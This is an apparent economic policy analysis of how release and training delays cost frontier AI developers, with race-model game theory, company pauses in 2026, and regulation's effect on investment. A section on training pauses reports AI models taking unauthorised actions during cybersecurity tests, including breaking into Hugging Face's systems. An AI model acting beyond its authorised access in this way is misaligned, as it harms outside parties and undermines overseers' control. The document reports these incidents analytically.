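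Customers also pay for quality when cheaper models are available. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent there.

Ball is therefore right that most of the money comes early, at least while the market is growing and each new version replaces the last. But this period lasts longer than the seven weeks a typical model spends at the top, and it ends gradually. Four months to a year seems a reasonable guess for its length, but nobody outside the companies has the sales figures to narrow it down.

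### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model generation costs $20 billion to develop and has a payback window of 26 weeks. To break even, it must earn about $0.77 billion of margin a week. A whole company could realistically earn that much from its sales, though one of its models might not. On the upper estimate above, Anthropic earned about $0.53 billion a week in the first half of 2026, and it would have earned about $1.1 billion a week in the third quarter if serving customers still took 27% of its computing bill.

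Now suppose a government postpones the release by 30 days, while a rival's better model will arrive on the same date as before. The developer loses 30 of its 182 days of sales:

loss = $20 billion × 30 ÷ 182 ≈ $3.3 billion

This is 16% of the development cost. The share depends only on the length of the delay relative to the window, so the choice of window strongly affects it.

| Payback window | Margin needed each week | Loss from a 30-day delay | Share of the $20 billion |
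|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median time at the top of Epoch AI's index) | $2.86 billion | $12.2 billion | 61% |
| 18 weeks (GPT-5's time as flagship) | $1.11 billion | $4.8 billion | 24% |
| 26 weeks | $0.77 billion | $3.3 billion | 16% |
| 52 weeks | $0.38 billion | $1.6 billion | 8% |

The $20 billion development cost enters the calculation only through the assumption that the model breaks even. Once a model is finished, that money has already been spent, and a delay costs the developer the margin it would have earned in the missing weeks. The same delay would cost the same $3.3 billion if the model had cost $1 billion to develop and would have earned $20 billion, but about $0.8 billion if it had cost $20 billion and would have earned only $5 billion. The price of a training run is therefore weak evidence of what delaying the model's release would cost.

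The example also assumes that the margin arrives evenly. If sales instead start from nothing at launch and grow steadily until the rival arrives, the delay removes the weeks with the highest sales, and the loss rises to about $6 billion. The loss is also about $6 billion if margins start high and fall steadily to zero by the date of the rival's launch. But if the margin rises steadily from zero because the whole market is growing, the delay removes only the first weeks, when the margin is smallest, and the loss is about $0.5 billion. Anthropic's sales in 2026 probably followed a mixture of these patterns, since new models and a fast-growing market both pushed them up.

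These figures leave out what the developer's older model earns while it remains on sale during the delay. If it earns half as much margin in those weeks as the new one would have, the $3.3 billion loss falls to about $1.6 billion. How much the older model earns depends on what rivals are selling. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can cut their spending at any time. Some who leave during a delay may never come back, in which case the loss continues after the release.

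A developer may also use the model internally. Anthropic wants its models to help build their successors, and according to Mowshowitz, it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Suppose a fifth of the model's value comes from internal use. Customers then have to supply only $0.62 billion a week, and a 30-day delay in public release costs $2.6 billion. A rule that also stopped internal use would cost the full $3.3 billion and could delay the next model.

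### When every developer waits

Most of the loss in this example occurs because the sales window has a fixed end date. If the government delays every rival's release by the same 30 days, the better model that would have ended the window also arrives 30 days later, and the developer still gets its 26 weeks of sales, a month late.

The developer then loses mainly the cost of capital, which is the return investors require for having their money tied up. Anthropic's junior debt yielded around 8.5% in the autumn of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, waiting another 30 days for $20 billion costs about $140 million. Shareholders take more risk than lenders and expect a higher return, but even at 20% a year the cost is about $330 million, a tenth of the loss from a one-sided delay.

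A delay costs more if the developer has to pay for chips that stand idle. The calculation so far leaves out the cost of serving customers because it assumes that the developer can use the chips that serve them for something else while it waits. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference to earn $2 billion of gross profit from GPT-5. At that ratio, the idle chips in the example would cost $6.6 billion over 30 days, twice the loss from the missing sales. At the ratio in the upper estimate for Anthropic, they would cost about $0.6 billion.

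Chips are unlikely to stand idle while computing is scarce, because a developer can use them for the older model or for more research. Anthropic could also rent less of the expensive short-term capacity that it blamed for its third-quarter loss. The danger would be greater in a slump, when the older model already had spare capacity and the developer still had to pay for long contracts.

An equal delay is difficult to arrange. The calculation requires each developer's launch to move by 30 days. If a government instead banned all releases for one calendar month, a company ready to launch on the first day would lose the whole month, while a rival that needed another six weeks of training would lose nothing and gain time to catch up.

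The government would also be unable to delay some developers. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If the United States delayed American companies by 30 days and Moonshot kept to its schedule, the American lead would shrink by about a quarter. The end of the window would then move by less than the release date, and part of the one-sided loss would return.

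## Do high costs make developers more careful or less?

High costs give developers reasons to be both more and less careful. A company that would lose billions of dollars in sales by waiting has a reason to release early, but a company with a large future income has more to lose if its model helps somebody commit a massacre. Theory alone can't settle which reason is stronger. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training or held back a model several times, so restraint is possible despite high costs. But most of those decisions concerned what the models might do on their own, and neither company put a dollar figure on what it gave up.

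### Money already spent

Once a developer has finished a model, no decision can recover the development cost. Economists call this a sunk cost, and it should not affect when the developer releases the model. Suppose a developer can release now or spend six weeks improving its safeguards. Waiting would lose $3 billion of margin but would cut the expected cost of lawsuits and departing customers by $4 billion. The developer should wait, whether the model cost $200 million or $20 billion to build. In general:

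release now if margin lost by waiting > expected losses avoided by waiting

High costs may also make developers less careful. A manager who persuaded the board to spend billions on a model may want to justify the expense, and so may judge its safety test results more leniently. Outsiders rarely see how a company decides on a release, so it is hard to know how much this matters.

Bills that a developer can't cancel work much like sunk costs, even when they fall due in the future. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of Anthropic's commitments are either non-cancellable or payable however much capacity it uses. Anthropic owes this money whether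 or not it releases its next model, so the bill itself is no reason to hurry the release.

Fixed bills do matter if the developer might run out of cash. A company close to bankruptcy may gamble on an early release, because its owners keep the gains if the release goes well, while its lenders and the victims bear most of the loss if it goes badly. Anthropic is not in that position, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, enough to pay the SpaceXAI bill for three and a half years. A developer with similar contracts and little cash would be under much more pressure.

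Developers that need new capital also have to consider how investors will view a delay. Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. But investors might dislike a scandal even more than a delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 while both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

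### What a rich company has to lose

Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the upper estimate in the previous section, the company earned about $1.1 billion of margin a week in the third quarter. Losing six weeks of that margin would cost $6.6 billion, or 0.5% of the company's market value. If a disaster would destroy the company, its shareholders should accept a six-week delay that lowers the chance of a disaster by more than half a percentage point. Even a smaller reduction would justify the delay, because older models would keep selling in the meantime.

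Less dramatic losses also give developers a reason to be careful. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may discover some of its models' abilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

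There are two problems with relying on this incentive. The company's calculation leaves out the victims' losses, unless a court makes the company pay for them. It may also be hard to prove after an attack which model the attacker used, or that the model made a difference.

The other problem is that the $1.3 trillion valuation depends on Anthropic remaining near the front. If falling behind would destroy the company as surely as a disaster would, a six-week delay that raised the chance of falling behind by more than half a percentage point would, on average, leave shareholders worse off. A high valuation gives a company more to lose from either outcome. Which risk matters more to it depends on how close its rivals are and whether they would wait too.

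### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used game theory to analyse this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their game, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

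A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams does best by choosing:

*s* = μ ÷ (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

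More teams and more enmity both lead to fewer precautions. A larger μ leads to more precautions, because skill then decides the race and teams gain less by cutting corners.

When all the capabilities are public, the leading team chooses:

*s* = lead over the second team ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

The leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

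In this model, information makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows its rival is close will cut its precautions to match. With μ and *e* both set to 1, two teams that know nothing about capabilities have a 50% chance of disaster. If they know everything, the chance averages 67%. With five teams, the figures are 80% and about 83%. These numbers illustrate the logic and are not forecasts.

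High development costs could affect the game in two ways, although the game doesn't model them. They keep out most competitors, which lowers the number of teams, *n*. They may also make a company more desperate to win, which raises enmity, *e*. In the first formula these effects can cancel out exactly, since halving the number of teams makes no difference if enmity doubles.

The game has one race and one winner, so it doesn't fit the AI business well. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in a quarter when its models were struggling against OpenAI's. A company that loses first place can therefore be more patient than a team in the game. Precautions can also help a developer compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in a practice when candidates gave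 it as their reason for turning those rivals down. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. This weakens the argument that a careful company has to be ahead.

In other respects the game is too optimistic. It assumes that every team treats a disaster as a total loss, while a real company can lose only what it owns. It also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, which is reasonable for an accident caused by the first very powerful AI but not for misuse. An attacker can choose any model that is good enough for the job, including the one with the weakest safeguards.

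The teams in the game also can't make agreements. Real developers can, and a few companies should find it easier to agree and to watch one another than many would. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a post calling for shared safety standards, so that cautious developers would not fall behind. It said it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It also published a measure of its models' progress, despite the commercial sensitivity, to help establish a common yardstick. Such openness would increase the danger in the game, but it could reduce the danger if the companies reach an agreement, because they could then check whether others are keeping to it. So far there is only a proposal, and it does not include Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

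### Anthropic changes its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, used to require the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew its safety controls. Firstpost reported that Anthropic removed that clause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

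Under the new version, Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts. The company will slow down when it can do so without losing, which is close to how the leading team behaves when capabilities are public.

Kaplan's argument has some force. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, customers would move to models that might have weaker safeguards. But every developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, nobody stops. The old pledge was valuable partly because it took the decision away from people who would be under commercial pressure at the time.

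### Releases held back over misuse

Anthropic first had its Mythos models in February 2026, the month it weakened its pledge, but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models before then. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

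This is the clearest case of a developer accepting a long delay to prevent misuse. It is harder to assess how much revenue Anthropic lost. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though Mythos was closed to the public for most of that time. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but Anthropic could evidently afford the delay. The delay was also an imperfect safeguard, since an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

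In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as calling such delays "costly". He did not give a figure or say when the pause would end. It did not cover every model, and Anthropic released new versions of Mythos and Fable, two of its leading models, on 9 November.

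### Pauses over what models did themselves

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 after its models, during an internal test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had also found that its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Sam Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety work. Anthropic said at the time that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report.

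About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work after its models took unauthorised actions in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and suspended outside cyber evaluations. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause.

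In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Later that month it halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Halting the rollout is stronger evidence of caution than pausing training, because a developer that shelves a finished model gives up immediate sales. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that no lab could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

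On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to training as well as the hold on releases, and some headlines confused the two. The company postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

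Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Employees can still use the model for safety and security work as soon as the company approves it for internal use. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

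A delay costs least before training starts, because the developer has not yet spent the money on the run and its chips can do other work in the meantime. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic said smaller-scale research would continue. The developer loses sales later if the finished model reaches customers six weeks late while rivals keep to their schedules. With the 26-week window used in the previous section, that would take away 23% of the model's sales period.

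Anthropic's delay is probably real, because the company disclosed in its prospectus in October that it was postponing pre-training by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It had already listed the delay among the risks to investors, which also suggests that it did not invent the delay for publicity after the share sale. Still, as Tech Trenches argues, outsiders can't verify the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to proceed.

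Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the delay may not have been the reason. Investors could have read about the delay a month earlier, and the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy. Still, the rise is some evidence against the idea that investors automatically punish a developer for slowing down.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The record supports the same conclusion about OpenAI. Both companies accepted delays of weeks or months, but neither stopped long enough to give up its place among the leaders, which is roughly what the race model would predict.

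These pauses are weaker evidence of how developers would respond to a risk of misuse. When a company's own agents break into another business, the company is plainly responsible and the victim knows whom to blame. If a terrorist used a model, the terrorist would bear the main guilt, and the developer could say that another model would have worked as well. Developers therefore have a stronger selfish reason to stop a misbehaving model than to withhold a useful one from a few dangerous customers. The Mythos delay shows that they will sometimes withhold a model over misuse, at least when the danger is a cyberattack and revenue is growing quickly. This record contains no comparably long delay over biological weapons.

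The two kinds of risk overlap. Better protection for model weights helps prevent misuse, because a thief could run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards. A model that breaks into computers on its own could also do so for a criminal. The training pauses may therefore have reduced the risk of misuse even where that was not their main purpose.

### How much computing goes to safety

A developer that continues to train and sell models can also show caution in how it divides its resources. The Indian Express reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted 6% of its computing for AI research and development to safety. The figure was 12% for "AI-driven" research and development, which presumably means work that AI systems do themselves. The percentages are shares of different totals, so they can't be added. Neither includes salaries, and one week chosen by the company may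 not be typical.

Safety's 6% share was worth about $15 million a week at Anthropic's average spending in the first half of 2026, and about $34 million a week at its third-quarter rate. This rough estimate assumes that research used all the computing that didn't serve customers, about 73% of the total.

Either figure is small compared with the cost of a delay. Doubling the computing used for safety for six months would cost less than $0.9 billion even at the higher rate, while a week without any sales could cost $1.1 billion. A developer worried about delay therefore has a good commercial reason to do more safety work earlier, if that would make a later pause shorter or unnecessary. More computing might not achieve this, because some safety problems may need new ideas, and Anthropic's prospectus says the returns on its safety investments are unclear.

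Skilled researchers may be scarcer than chips. According to the prospectus, safety research competes with model development for them as well as for computing and money. By November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The second group is about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed at the end of September, but it is probably a much larger share of those who know how to train a frontier model.

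## Does the prospect of regulation deter investors?

Investors who expect a government to delay or block models may refuse to pay for the data centres that future models need, or ask for a higher return, before any regulation exists. Economic theory explains why they would, and studies of other industries have found signs of it. The effect is hard to see in AI in 2026. Anthropic signed more contracts and raised record sums after the US government restricted finished models in June, and the autumn fall in AI shares had other likely causes. A large effect looks unlikely so far, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

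### When the terms change after the money is spent

The hold-up problem is the risk that another party will change the terms of an investment once it cannot be undone. Suppose a cluster of chips costs $10 billion to build and would earn $12 billion over its life from frontier models, but only $6 billion if rented out for other work. Once the cluster is built, a government could impose rules costing the owner up to $6 billion, and the owner would still do better to comply than to leave the frontier business.

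Investors consider the chance of new rules before they build a cluster. A $10 billion cluster that would earn $12 billion under existing rules offers a return of 20%. If investors think there is a one-in-four chance of new rules that would cost them $4 billion, they expect to earn $11 billion, a return of 10%. Investors who need 15% won't build the cluster unless it could earn $12.5 billion under existing rules. The government may have no intention of changing the rules, but it can't easily prove that.

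An investor takes more risk if the equipment has few other uses. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA said Google's TPU chips are riskier to lease out again than Nvidia's because fewer customers use them (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, 2026).

Companies can also impose worse terms on one another after an investment has been made. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing but also develop rival models. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic warned investors its business could be harmed if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access to computing.

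### Why investors may wait

Uncertainty about the law can hold back investment even when the expected profit would justify it. Suppose the $10 billion cluster will earn $16 billion if next year's law is mild and $7 billion if it is strict, and the two are equally likely. Building now gives an expected profit of $1.5 billion. An investor who waits a year can build only if the law is mild, which gives an even chance of a $6 billion profit. The expected profit from waiting is therefore $3 billion next year, or about $2.7 billion today at a 10% discount rate, so the investor does better to wait. If the cluster were certain to earn $11.5 billion, the average of the two outcomes, the investor would build now.

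Waiting has this value because the investor can't recover the $10 billion after a strict law passes. But if a late start would lose the investor $3 billion of earnings to rivals, waiting is worth only about $1.4 billion, and building now is the better choice. AI developers are probably closer to this second case, because they compete for scarce computing capacity and Anthropic usually buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

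A developer can also reserve computing capacity and keep the right to cancel. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end it on 90 days' notice once its initial periods finish in early 2027.

### A known review and an unpredictable ban

The model in the earlier example would earn $20 billion of margin over 26 weeks. A 30-day review costs its developer about $3.3 billion if rivals don't have to wait. If there is instead no review but a one-in-six chance that the government will block the model for 180 days, the average delay is still 30 days and the average loss is still $3.3 billion, but the developer loses either nothing or almost all of the $20 billion.

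This matters a great deal to lenders. Suppose the developer has borrowed $12 billion and will repay it from this model's margin. With the review, it earns $16.7 billion and can repay in full. With the possible ban, the lenders have a one-in-six chance of getting almost nothing. To recover their $12 billion on average, they would have to ask for about $14.4 billion, which is 20% interest for the risk of a ban alone.

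In theory this leaves the developer no worse off on average, because the extra interest only offsets the lenders' losses. In practice, bankruptcy is expensive, and some lenders can't hold risky debt at any price. The developer can also plan around a review of known length, for example by ordering computing for a later date, but not around a ban that may never come.

But a predictable review doesn't always deter investors less than the risk of a ban. A ban can't cost more than the model's whole margin, however long it lasts. A one-in-twelve chance of a 360-day ban also gives an average delay of 30 days, but its average cost is only about $1.7 billion. An investor with stakes in many developers might prefer that risk to a certain wait for every model, at least if each developer's risk of a ban were independent of the others'.

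### How investors pay for AI in 2026

Anthropic's commitments far exceed its cash. It held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, little more than in June. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of that in the year after September and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

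Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion on 2 November, superseding outside estimates of up to $807 billion, which mixed minimum payments with upper limits. Of the new total, $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approvals, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining 76% is firm, close to the share of about 80% in an earlier, confidential prospectus. These firm commitments shift much of the risk of regulation from the suppliers to Anthropic.

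Anthropic has enough cash to cover next year's bills, but not later ones. Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect it to generate positive annual free cash flow until 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Until then it will probably need outside money, so investors' views on regulation matter.

Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres, depend less on investors' opinions. Muppidi and Huang point out in *Future in motion* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have money and credit histories that younger companies lack. They can pay for capital expenditure out of operating cash flow, the cash their existing businesses bring in. Once capital expenditure exceeds that cash flow, even a hyperscaler must use its savings or raise outside money, and nervous lenders can then increase its borrowing costs.

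In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's deals that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. In the largest of these deals, a separate company borrows money to buy Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments go towards the debt. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, promises to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders price the risk accordingly, charging 5.75% interest on most of the debt Broadcom supports and 8.5% on another $4.5 billion without its support.

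Epoch AI says lenders would ordinarily demand a higher return from Anthropic because they have little evidence of how it would perform through changes in regulation, technology or competition. The gap of 2.75 percentage points reflects all these risks, and also that the unsupported lenders are repaid last, so regulation can account for only part of it. The study covers one company, and much of the financing was arranged in early 2026, so it can't show how lenders reacted to the June restrictions.

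Anthropic's credit rating is another obstacle to cheap borrowing. KBRA rated the company BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade, the category lenders regard as relatively safe. Bond managers expect the three main agencies to put it in the same range, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Many pension funds and insurers can't buy bonds below investment grade. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts the investment-grade market at $8.6 trillion and the US market for lower-rated bonds at about $1.7 trillion.

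*Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax, as saying that Anthropic's credit rating would depend on its payment schedule, its short history and its circular dealings with suppliers. He didn't mention regulation, but a long ban could still affect Anthropic's finances through its contracts. UA.News reports that Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. If Anthropic had issued all the notes and a ban caused it to miss those conditions, it would owe about $1.7 billion more in interest a year.

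### Before and after the June restrictions

If the June orders had frightened investors badly, Anthropic should have found it harder to sign contracts and raise money afterwards. Tom's Hardware calculates that it took on about $245 billion of new minimum commitments between the end of June and late October. The amounts it had agreed with its largest suppliers also rose between the confidential prospectus that Reuters saw in September and the public version of November:

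| Supplier | September ($ billion) | November ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161 | 161 |
| Google | 111 | 121 |
| SpaceXAI (upper limit) | 85 | 121 |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 |
| Microsoft | 31 | 45 |
| Total | 498 | 558 |

The pace of Anthropic's new commitments may have slowed. In the first half of 2026, its minimum purchase commitments rose by about $210 billion and its commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose by about $270 billion, a total of roughly $80 billion a month. The $245 billion in new commitments after June comes to a little over $60 billion a month. But the two monthly figures don't count quite the same things, and the pace depends heavily on when Anthropic signs a few very large contracts.

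Lenders also remained willing to lend. In September, a group of banks increased Anthropic's credit line from about $3 billion to $15 billion. In October, Blackstone and three banks agreed to provide $63 billion for more chips, with less protection than in the earlier deal. Broadcom had supported 87% of the debt in that deal, but its new guarantee covers losses only up to 72.5% of the outstanding amount.

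Anthropic then raised more in November than any company had raised in a share sale before. It priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The public offering brought in $93.5 billion, a small part of which went to the founders, and orders exceeded $500 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Another $26 billion came from a private sale to companies including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google. The private sale is weaker evidence of confidence, because those buyers profit when Anthropic buys computing.

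The June orders may still have had an effect. Anthropic's revenue was growing so quickly that investors might have offered more without the orders. Companies may also have negotiated some of the later contracts before June. A successful company is also a poor test of whether regulation deters investors, since a weaker company's failure to raise money might never have become public.

Borrowing costs did rise. Lenders agreed to junior debt from Anthropic's chip deals at 8.5%, but by late November it had traded at yields above 10%. An extra 1.5 percentage points on $100 billion of borrowing would cost $1.5 billion a year. Regulation could have contributed, but bond investors were openly worried about the $900 billion of commitments, and interest rates were rising generally.

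### The autumn fall in AI shares

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's first day of trading on 19 November. Anthropic's shares opened that day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. By 24 November they were at $81.91, below the offer price. Reported valuations of the company ranged from $1.18 trillion to $1.5 trillion at nearly the same share price, probably because some included employees' options.

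The fall began more than three months after the June orders, so the orders probably did not trigger it. Janice Quek of the research firm CFRA told WGCU that people were worried about an AI bubble, how companies were financing AI and whether the investment would pay off. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* also cites rising interest rates, sales by insiders and cheaper open-weight models.

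The share sale had problems of its own. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reports complaints about how the banks allocated the shares, and one investor said there was "a lot of supply to absorb". Anthropic's shares fell even on 23 November, when the Nasdaq had its best day since April 2025 after Nvidia brought back its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The wider market therefore can't explain all of the decline in Anthropic's shares.

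Politics may still have played a part. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggests that AI helped Democrats sceptical of data centres win the midterm elections. Investors could reasonably expect more regulation as a result. A limit on building data centres would affect them differently from a delay to a model, because it would hurt companies that planned to build but make existing data centres scarcer and possibly more valuable.

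Share prices can't show how investors reacted in June, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares then. If the government restricts Anthropic's models again and the news comes as a surprise, researchers could measure the reaction by comparing Anthropic's share price with the rest of the market on the day of the announcement.

### Evidence from medical devices and European start-ups

Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examined how long companies waited for US approval of high-risk medical devices. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 34% (7.2 months) longer than later entrants. Stern roughly estimated that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, but the regulator approved devices considerably faster once it had published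 objective guidelines. This supports the idea that companies suffer partly from not knowing what a regulator wants.

Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers. The cost of delay could explain this, since they have less money to operate on while they wait, but they may avoid new markets for other reasons. Her estimate of that cost doesn't apply to AI, because devices can sell for many years, whereas a 7.2-month delay is longer than the 26-week payback window in the example above.

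The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared the change in venture investment in EU technology companies with the change in the United States over the same period. Relative to the American companies, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

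These effects are large, but they were measured only over the first months under the law, when some investors may only have postponed deals. If money moved from European companies to American ones, the comparison also overstates the loss to Europe, because the American figures rose as the European ones fell. A start-up facing permanent compliance costs is in a different position from a company worth over a trillion dollars that waits 30 days.

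Still, the study suggests that advance notice does not necessarily make a rule harmless. The EU adopted the law two years before it took effect, and investment apparently fell anyway, perhaps partly because investors knew the text but not how strictly regulators would enforce it.

### How rules could attract investment

Regulation can also reassure investors, because the alternative may be a disaster followed by a sudden crackdown. Suppose a crackdown would cost the owner of a cluster $8 billion, and a safety rule that costs the owner $0.3 billion lowers the chance of one from 10% to 5%. The rule reduces the owner's expected loss from a crackdown by $0.4 billion, which is more than it costs, so investors should welcome it. If it lowered the chance only to 8%, the reduction would be $0.16 billion, and investors would be right to object.

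A developer can't get all of this protection by being careful on its own, because a rival's model could cause the disaster and the government might then restrict everyone. So investors in a careful company have a reason to want rules that also bind its competitors. But the rules protect investors only if they make a disaster less likely and investors believe the government will keep to them. If officials can still block any model without notice, investors bear the cost of complying and still face the hold-up problem.

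## Does high cost keep dangerous capabilities in few hands?

High cost keeps the newest capabilities in few hands, but only for months. Few companies can pay to develop a leading model, yet the price of matching one falls quickly. In 2026, on most measures, the best models that anyone could download were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A government that restricts a closed model therefore gains a limited amount of time, and the value of that time depends on how defenders use it.

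### The case for cost as a barrier

If a leading model costs billions of dollars to develop, a terrorist group or a criminal gang can't make one. The few companies that can are well known and need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Officials can question their managers, test their models and step in quickly when something goes wrong.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in the most expensive general-purpose models, so watching the few largest buyers of computing should cover the worst risks "at least for a time". The top of the field is concentrated. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index has come from the United States.

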